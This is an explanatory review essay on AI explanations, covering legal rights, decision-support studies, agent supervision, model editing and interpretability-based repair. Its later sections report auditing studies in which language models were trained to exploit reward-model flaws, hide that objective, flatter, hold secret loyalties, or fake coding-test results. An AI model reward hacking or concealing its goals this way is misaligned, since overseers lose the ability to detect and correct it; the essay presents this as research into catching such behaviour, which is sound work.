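| Legal right | Changing circumstances | Correcting a record | Contesting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR access and rectification | Little help | Main purpose | Little help |
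| GDPR information about the logic | Helps if it covers what different data would have done | Shows which data to check | Shows what to object to |
| GDPR right to contest | Little help | Lets her point out the error | Lets her object to how the rule treated her |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Little help | May show which data to check | Shows the system's role and the main elements |
| US credit notices | Gives the factor but not the amount | Shows which data to check | Reveals some of what the lender counts |

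None of these laws requires an organisation to work out what the person could do to succeed next time, or to promise that those steps will work. The laws are more useful to people who think a decision was wrong than to people who want to qualify for a different decision.

### Would a justification be better?

Even a perfect explanation of how the bank reached its decision wouldn't show that the decision was fair. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) conclude that people should ask for a justification instead. They rely on the distinction between motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which favour an action. An explanation should supply the motivating reasons, but they think a justification needs only normative ones.

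One of their examples is a program that decides which patients receive donated organs. They argue that the moral question is whether it distributes the organs acceptably, which an account of how it works can't settle. Another is a program that predicts when a patient will die. A doctor who can explain the prediction still has to decide whether to tell the patient. They propose that an algorithm is justifiable if the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms has an acceptable ethical justification. If it is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it, much as they take paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust the drug because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

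Two of the three, Babic and Cohen, had earlier criticized the explanations themselves. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), they object that popular methods produce after-the-fact explanations that are not unique, not sincere and a poor guide to action. One such method, LIME, builds a simple straight-line model that approximates the complicated one for cases close to a particular applicant's, then presents the simple model's weights as the reasons for the decision. For the next applicant it builds a different simple model with different weights, and the bank used neither simple model to make its decisions.

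Wachter and colleagues criticize these methods in a similar way. In their example, a score rises and falls as one factor changes, and the goal is to lower it to −10. According to one straight-line approximation, setting the factor to −2.5 would achieve this, but the model's actual score there is 91.5. Their own method searches by trying values on the real model, and finds that 2.15 works. A counterfactual explanation computed this way is therefore at least true of the program, but it isn't unique, as Ruth's two answers show, and it doesn't reveal the program's reasons.

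Babic and colleagues are right about people who contest a rule. If Ruth objects to losing three points for a payment she missed in hospital, hearing again that the program took them off doesn't help her. The bank has to show why the penalty is reasonable, and an appeal to common sense alone can't show that. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgic-Hlaca and others in which algorithms that mainly used features people considered fair were slightly more racist and less accurate. The bank would need evidence about whom its rule refuses and whether those people would have repaid.

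But a justification of the rule doesn't help someone whose record is wrong. Even if the bank's formula were as fair and accurate as possible, the bank would still have refused Ruth because her file listed a payment she had made as missed. If she asked for a justification, the bank could truthfully reply that people with two missed payments often fail to repay, and she still wouldn't know that her file contained an error.

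Babic and colleagues compare a justifiable algorithm to a trial judge whose decision is appealed. In many American appeals, the higher court checks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether they were the judge's actual reasons, and it accepts the facts as the trial court found them. That is a good model for reviewing a rule, but Ruth is disputing the facts, so someone has to re-examine them, and she needs to know which ones to challenge. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it held that people can't fully use their right to contest an automated decision unless they can first understand the reasons for it.

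Another of their examples weakens their argument here. They imagine a transparent program for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They conclude that understanding is not enough for trust, since anyone who learned of this flaw would trust the program less. That is a fair conclusion, but the patient is better off knowing. If the hospital had told him only that its program distributed organs well overall, which would have been nearly true, he would not have known there was anything to contest.

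## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

When the shop refuses a refund or the bank refuses a loan, the customer or applicant learns of the decision only after it is made. A sales assistant who sees the AI agent's recommendation can overrule it first. Suppose the agent recommends refusing a refund and gives a reason. The sales assistant might notice that the refusal is wrong, trace it to the false delivery date, and get the record corrected. Or she might only notice that the refusal is wrong. If she overrules it because the customer seems honest, the next clerk will still see 1 March in the record. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

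### More agreement, right or wrong

By 2020, several studies had found that people make better decisions with an AI's help when the AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. People may therefore have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often, without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

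Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school exam. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for logic questions it was a short argument the researchers had prepared. Workers who judged reviews earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

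On the beer reviews, workers got 82% right alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Workers and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but adding the explanation didn't improve accuracy further. The other two tasks gave the same result. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

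Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. On a logic question with four options, someone who rejects the AI's answer still has three to choose from. Still, 63% of workers who saw these explanations on the logic questions found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

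### When an answer is cheap to check

Two members of that team later proposed a reason for such results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Suppose an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. If it gives no explanation, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. For many hard problems in computer science, too, finding a solution can take an enormous amount of time but checking a proposed one is quick.

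Highlighting the words in a review that influenced the AI doesn't allow this kind of check, because "wonderful" could influence it just as much in a sarcastic review. Highlights that match what the reader already thinks reassure her, and she may explain away those that don't. Even in the maze, the line can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it. If the line crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

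Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that five did, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it had also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, when the results were already public. One of their five successes is a quiz study that Bansal and colleagues had listed among those in which the pair did not beat the AI.

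Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They define **overreliance** as accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and they suspect that people often do this because checking isn't worth the effort. In one earlier study, people estimated a meal's nutritional content from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Estimating the content of each ingredient and adding up the results takes about as much work as estimating the whole meal, so the explanation saved no effort.

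In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer, but in easy mazes explanations made no difference. The benefit grew when the explanation was easier to check, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. Because the experiments varied the effort and the reward directly, they provide stronger evidence than a comparison of past studies. However, anyone can check a path through a maze by eye, while a judge can't check a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend at the time of the decision, however well the AI explains it.

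Fok and Weld conclude that for decisions like these it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. The line through the maze helps even if the AI found the exit in some other way. Faithfulness did matter to the loan applicant who wasted a year because a false explanation blamed her job, since she was trying to change whatever the model had responded to, while the person in the maze only wants to know whether an answer is right. If the agent shows the sales assistant the courier's slip beside the record, she can see that the refusal is wrong whether or not the agent used the date, but whoever has to stop the agent from making more such refusals needs to know if it did. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging.

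### A fault nobody suspects

The explanation that exposed snow as the husky classifier's cue for "wolf" was meant for debugging. Somebody who sees the snow highlighted can easily tell what went wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also work when nobody suspects the false cue. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images.

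To create such models, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They then tested whether a model relied on this cue by adding it to images that the model had put in other categories. If the model now put more than 85% of those images in the cue's category, they classed it as faulty, and if it put fewer than 10% there, they classed it as normal.

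Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on a false cue. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the pixels that mattered, scores for how much the model depended on certain concepts, or the training images that had influenced it most. The table gives the median ratings.

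| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model only to the middle of the scale. The training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. The only group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and the concept scores. But the concept method tests only concepts that somebody has listed in advance, so it can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

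The heat maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on an image, the maps often highlighted it even for models that didn't use it, so an engineer could spend weeks removing a cue that made no difference. And an engineer who already suspects the tag doesn't need a heat map. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes, as the researchers did. What she needed from the explanation was a reason to suspect the tag in the first place, and that is where it failed. (The results cover only image models and three kinds of explanation.)

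### Reviewing decisions in a fixed order

People might get more out of an explanation if they had a procedure for using it. In the mid-1970s the US Army devised the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss a training exercise by working through a set series of questions. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for people who assess an AI agent. After learning the rules and the agent's objective, the assessor repeats these steps:

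1. She writes down what she thinks should happen next.
2. She watches the agent act and describes what happened.
3. She suggests why it happened, and then sees the agent's explanation.
4. She describes what she would change about the decision.

The order of the third step makes sense because, as Fok and Weld note, people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it. In two small studies, participants reported that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. When the explanation included the agent's predictions about the game it was playing, participants could also show that some of those predictions were false. But every participant used the procedure, so these studies couldn't show how people would have done without it.

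Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. Participants watched an AI lose a game in which two sides build troops and attack each other's bases, and at two points they looked for problems in its reasoning. Everyone saw the same diagrams of the moves the AI had considered, the replies it predicted, and its estimated chance of winning after each. The diagrams contained ten errors. In one, the AI predicted two troops of a certain type in the next round, although it could see only one building that produced them and each building can make only one per round. One group used the review procedure, which also made them finish one row of a diagram before starting another and let them label the problems they found. The other group searched as they liked.

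| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real errors | 18% | 12% |

In Khanna and colleagues' study, people who used the procedure found about three times the share of errors that people without it found. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference here. People using the procedure still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of what they reported was not on the researchers' list.

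Both groups had the same explanation, so the procedure must have made the difference, but the experiment can't show whether the questions, the fixed order or the labels mattered most. A procedure that makes people more critical could also lead them to reject good decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing people to think, for example by delaying the explanation, made them agree less often with the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. In the present experiment, however, the share of reported errors that were real went up.

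The experiment tested whether people could locate faults. Khanna and colleagues point out that locating a fault may not be enough to fix it, just as identifying a disease may not be enough to cure it.

### Following an agent through its steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to book a trip or edit a set of photographs, and if one goes wrong, the person supervising it has to find it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents in 40 trials. Participants usually checked whether the final result was right, read through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent what to correct, and waited while it redid the rest. They looked for the source of a problem in 35 trials and made a correction in 33.

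Participants had trouble both noticing errors and locating them. In two hotel bookings, they didn't identify the error because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In three trials of a cooking game, they saw that the result was wrong and searched the steps, but missed the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. The agents' descriptions of their actions could also mislead participants. In the most common type of error, the description didn't match the action. One read "click July 4th" when the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

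Zhou and colleagues then asked when an agent should stop and let the user check its work. If it gets each step right with probability p, the chance that its first mistake comes at step m is

p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)

For each possible checkpoint, their model adds the time needed to confirm the result to the expected time lost to a mistake. This includes the time spent inspecting the steps up to the mistake, correcting it, and redoing everything from there to the checkpoint. The model then picks the checkpoints that minimise the total time for the whole task.

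For the shopping task, the model used eight steps of 20 seconds each and a p of 0.875, so the agent would complete only 34% of runs without a mistake. Suppose it goes wrong at the first step. A user who checks only at the end waits for all eight steps twice. If she also checks after the fourth step, the agent repeats only the first four steps before continuing, which saves her 80 seconds minus the time the extra check takes.

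In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, these checkpoints cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 people preferred them to a single check at the end. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Users had the same kind of step-by-step record in both conditions, so the benefit came from looking at it sooner and having less to search. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

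But the experiment made correction unusually easy. Users clicked on the first wrong step, and the agent redid that step and everything after it. They didn't have to work out why the step was wrong or what instruction would fix it.

Finding the wrong step can be even harder in a model's written reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a chain of thought into sentences, checks factual claims against web searches, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It marks suspicious steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. On 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, asked to judge each sentence using the best prompt tested, found 66% of the errors,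 and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms because a user can dismiss one by checking a single sentence, whereas a missed error may force the user to read everything.

Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two problems. A mathematics student with little knowledge of AI traced a wrong answer back through a chain of 97 steps to a subtraction where the model needed to borrow from the thousands column but didn't reduce the digit there. She also found errors that the model had later tried to correct and that had little effect on later steps. The first error marked in red may therefore not be the one that needs correcting.

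Participants rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. But these ratings measure how helpful people found the tool, and nobody attempted the problems with plain text for comparison. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants preferred explanations that didn't make them more accurate.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks, since a path through a maze is easy to check, unlike a prediction about a defendant. People's prior knowledge also matters. On the book reviews, but not on the other two tasks, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves and relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. In the cooking game, two experienced players went straight to the moments that mattered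 instead of reading the agent's steps in order.

Knowing the task can help people catch an AI's mistakes, even if they have no training in AI. Khanna and colleagues' participants had none, but they knew that a building can't produce two troops in one round. Likewise, a sales assistant may suspect a delivery date that matches the dispatch date, while an engineer who understands the model may see nothing odd about it.

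People also search differently when they expect to find errors. Khanna and colleagues told participants that the AI would lose and asked them to find problems. In the experiment on checkpoints, six of each person's seven trials contained an error. A sales assistant who has seen the agent handle 200 returns correctly has less reason to read its explanation of the next one. She would probably catch a smaller share of errors than those participants did, and a shop that relies on her supervision could test this by occasionally giving her a case with a planted error.

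Finally, experiments differ in what they let people do about an error. Participants who judged reviews or solved mazes could only reject the AI's answer, which fixes that case, but the AI will make the same mistake again. In 2015, Todd Kulesza and colleagues tried **explanatory debugging**, in which users corrected a text classifier through its explanations. If the classifier gives a word too much weight, for example, its explanation can show the user which weight to change. The correction can then also affect later messages.

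According to Dodge and colleagues, Kulesza found that making a system's predictions more transparent helped people understand how it worked. In another of his studies, the people whose understanding improved most were also the best at adjusting a system's recommendations to suit themselves. That fits the idea that understanding a system helps people correct it, though people who learn quickly might be good at both.

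ReasonDiag deliberately does not correct mistakes, and several participants complained that it "only marks it but does not resolve it". People may also choose to fix mistakes themselves. In two of the trials Zhou and colleagues observed, the agent had made minor mistakes in a document, and the participants preferred to download the file and fix them by hand. This was quicker, but the agent would get no feedback to help it do better on the next document.

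Giving people a control doesn't guarantee that they can correct anything with it. Dodge and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer systems they can control even when the controls don't work. If the shop adds a "wrong date" button to the agent's screen, the assistant may feel that she has fixed the problem each time she presses it. The manager can check whether she has by submitting the same return again and seeing which date the agent uses.

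## Does finding the cause inside a model show how to fix it?

A sales assistant can correct only what appears on her screen, but a developer can look inside the model for whatever produces the wrong decisions and try to change it. The developer's success depends partly on how much of the model she can read, so it helps to start with one that people can read completely.

The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It adds up a separate term for each factor, plus terms for some pairs of factors:

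log-odds of dying = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The model has 56 terms, and a doctor can view each one on a graph. The graph for age is low and flat for young patients and climbs steeply after 67, as expected. But the graph for asthma shows that having a history of it lowers the predicted risk, even though asthma is a lung disease and should make pneumonia more dangerous.

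Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients usually got prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems, which kept their risk low. So the model's predictions were accurate for patients who got that care. But if a hospital used the scores to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had protected them.

Because the model's terms add up, a doctor can edit it without retraining it, either by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing a curve on the screen. But setting the term to zero removes any effect of asthma from the prediction. If untreated asthma actually adds 0.4 to the log-odds of dying, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5, the edited model would still understate an untreated asthma patient's odds by about a third.

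Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse. The new model might pick up the same effect from another factor common among asthma patients, such as an inhaler prescription. It would then still underestimate these patients' risk, but the error would be harder to find because no graph would be labeled "asthma". A better repair is to add the missing factor, for instance whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retrain. The model could then attribute the patients' survival to their treatment, and would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

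The graph exposed the problem but couldn't show which of these repairs to choose. To decide, Caruana and colleagues had to find out how hospitals treat people with asthma. A surprising graph can also be accurate. In the same model, younger cancer patients have a higher risk than older ones, perhaps because people who develop cancer young tend to be critically ill. A doctor who changed that pattern might remove a real difference in risk.

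### Inputs, training data and activations

A language model has billions of weights and no graph for each factor. Researchers have several ways to find what caused an output, and each suggests a different place to repair the model.

**Feature attribution** estimates how much each part of the input contributed. One method compares two inputs, such as the shop's record with 1 March and the same record with 21 March:

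estimated effect = slope of the output × change in the input

The slope is how fast the output moves when that part of the input changes slightly. A computer can calculate the slopes for every part at once, so the method takes little compute, but a slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose an agent's tendency to refuse hardly changes between 40 and 39 days but drops sharply around 30. The slope at 40 days is close to zero, so the date seems not to matter. A slower method averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used ten points and got much better estimates for the parts of a model where a single slope had understated the effect.

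If an attribution points to the delivery date, the manager can check the record. But if it points to the words "this is ridiculous" in the customer's message, the input has no error to fix. The developer has learned which habit to look for in the model, but not where it came from or how to remove it.

**Data tracing** looks for the training examples behind a decision. Its main tool, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on a given case would change if one training example counted for less. The developer can then relabel or delete harmful examples and retrain. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists some successes. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and make a model more accurate. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used them to remove bad demonstrations from a robot's training data, and got state-of-the-art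 results with 33% of the original data.

Tracing a decision to training examples and deleting them works well when particular examples are bad. In the pneumonia case, tracing would presumably have led to the records of asthma patients who recovered, but those records could all have been accurate, and deleting them would have left the model with less information about asthma. A habit of refusing angry customers might come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little, with no single one worth deleting.

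**Activation interventions** change what happens inside the model while it runs. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers that it computes along the way are its activations. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher", which should lead to "is", and "The teachers", which should lead to "are". A researcher runs the model on both, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures the difference:

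effect = output with the activation replaced − original output

Replacing an activation is an intervention, so if it makes "are" much more likely, that activation matters for telling singular from plural. The developer can then edit the weights around that point, or adjust the activation every time the model runs, which researchers call steering. Either way, she hopes to repair only the faulty part and avoid the expense and side effects of retraining. She is assuming that the place where she found the cause is also the best place to make the change.

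### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that assumption on the simplest kind of content, single facts. Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), examines a method called **causal tracing**, which Meng and colleagues had introduced a year earlier:

1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In this example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
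2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the saved activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The more it recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

Meng and colleagues found that the average effect was largest in early-to-middle layers, so they designed ROME, an editing method, to rewrite facts there. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

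Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and traced each one. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and repeated the edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Tracing gave little guidance on where to edit. If it had helped, edits at a layer would have worked better on facts that tracing had located there, giving a positive correlation. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts seemed to be stored well away from layer 6, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

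ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had plenty of room to help, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to success when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which imitates the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

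Their tentative explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Something similar could happen in the shop. Tom enters a false date at the packing bench, the computer copies it to the order record, and the record appears on the clerk's screen. If the manager changes the date on the screen, the clerk will pay, although the mistake began at the bench and is still in the record. Tracing finds where the information is stored, which is not necessarily where a change would work best.

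Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. It had helped show that activations at the last word of the subject, such as "Needle", matter most for recalling a fact, and ROME works better there than at other words. They studied only short factual sentences in two models that are small by today's standards.

Later work complicates this result but doesn't overturn it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so tracing errors don't explain the lower correlation. These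 correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so even 0.98 doesn't show that tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it. The paper's solution is to try edits at many places and measure which work.

### A repair that started inside the model

Marks and colleagues had more success with a different kind of fault. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell descriptions of professors from descriptions of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do well by relying on gender, and it largely did.

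A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it matters doesn't reveal much. Marks and colleagues used a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features:

activation = (strength₁ × feature₁) + (strength₂ × feature₂) + … + constant + error

Most strengths are zero for any given input, and people rated the resulting features as easier to interpret than the original units. The researchers then estimated which features affected the classifier's output. A person looked at what each of these features responded to and switched off those they judged unrelated to profession. The table shows results on balanced data, which included female professors and male nurses.

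| Classifier | Right about profession | Output matches gender | Right about profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After switching off features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, that the classifier labeled least accurately. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

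The repair needed no examples of male nurses or female professors. The person making it didn't need to know in advance that gender was the problem, but only had to recognise a gender feature as irrelevant. Retraining on the original examples could not have corrected the fault, because gender predicted the right answer in all of them. With balanced data, however, ordinary training did slightly better than the repair on the worst-performing group, without anyone examining the model's internals. Examining them was therefore valuable mainly because balanced data were missing.

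The goal of the repair also matters. Hase and colleagues were trying to replace one fact with another, while Marks and colleagues only needed the classifier to stop using certain information. Marks and colleagues also changed the same features whose effect they had measured, so finding the cause led more directly to the fix. Their method still depends on how well the autoencoder separates features. If one feature stood for both "woman" and "nurse", switching it off would remove useful information along with the bias. The autoencoder's error term, which nobody can interpret, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

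*SAEBench* (2025) turns this kind of repair into an automated test of autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before)

By this formula, switching off the features in the table above would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the test to compare a new way of training autoencoders with the standard one. The new way was consistently better on one language model, but on another the standard way was slightly better when few features were active at once. The automated test leaves out the hardest part of the original task, which is for a person to notice the fault. The software selects features using the unwanted signal that it is supposed to remove, so the test measures only how cleanly an autoencoder lets someone remove a fault they already know about.

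### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and a different group of colleagues ran an "auditing game" to test whether investigators could notice an unknown fault. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the language model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The teams had several kinds of tools, so their success alone doesn't show that they needed to look inside the model.

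Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model so that others could study it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited the flaws, and finally to resist questions about its motives. It would tell a user that July has "31.0 days" and give a harmless reason when asked about such habits. After the last stage of training, it almost never revealed its objective under automated questioning, and two methods of sampling text outside its usual role also failed to reveal it.

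Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature inside the model that was active when the model recommended films, added decimals or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about the flaws. An auditor who noticed this would have good reason to suspect that these odd habits had a common source. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who relied on that description could easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a new game with human teams, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

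In a later, larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if at least one was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

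| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second AI that wrote many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that used its internals helped somewhat with the models that were easier to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models trained most thoroughly in concealment, the investigator did slightly worse using these tools than using conversation alone. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

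The investigator sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The investigator saw that a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems was active, and it asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but it never tested whether the model faked solutions. In another case, the investigator saw features connected with regulation and criticism of governments, and it asked about AI policy until the model showed its bias against regulating AI. It found this bias in 8 of 16 runs with these features, 1 of 16 without them, and 15 of 16 with the second AI's text openings.

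The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might learn more from the same evidence. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow training, so they may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually. In the 2025 game and its successors, investigators had to name the behaviour but not remove it, so the results are evidence about diagnosis, not repair.

### Judging explanations by what people do with them

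Results like these have led Orgad and colleagues to argue that the field should judge work on model internals partly by its **actionability**, meaning whether it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside the research itself. They ask how precisely a paper describes the action and how well the researchers tested whether it works, so a claim such as "this could inform safety research" does badly on both criteria.

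They also want explanations in terms that the person making the repair can use. A developer looking for a bug gains little from hearing that layers 7 and 9 interact, and a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on a medically relevant sign, not which pixels mattered. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

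Their most demanding proposal is that researchers compare these methods with simpler ones, such as rewording the instructions or training the model a little more. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which both simpler methods often controlled language models better than methods based on internals did. Access is another obstacle, because most methods based on internals need a model's weights and activations. A shop that rents its AI agent from a developer can't use those methods.

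The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value, and some of the editing methods they praise grew out of earlier studies that proposed no repair. But someone with a faulty model has to choose among the repairs available now, so for them the comparison with simpler methods is fair.

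### Repair without explanation

If more training often works better, a developer might skip the explanation. She could measure the failure, try many ways of retraining the model, and keep whichever makes the failure rarer without harming anything else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents. Groups of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five tests. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved.

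The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method therefore had to improve the model's results on every test to score above zero. It also had to preserve the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

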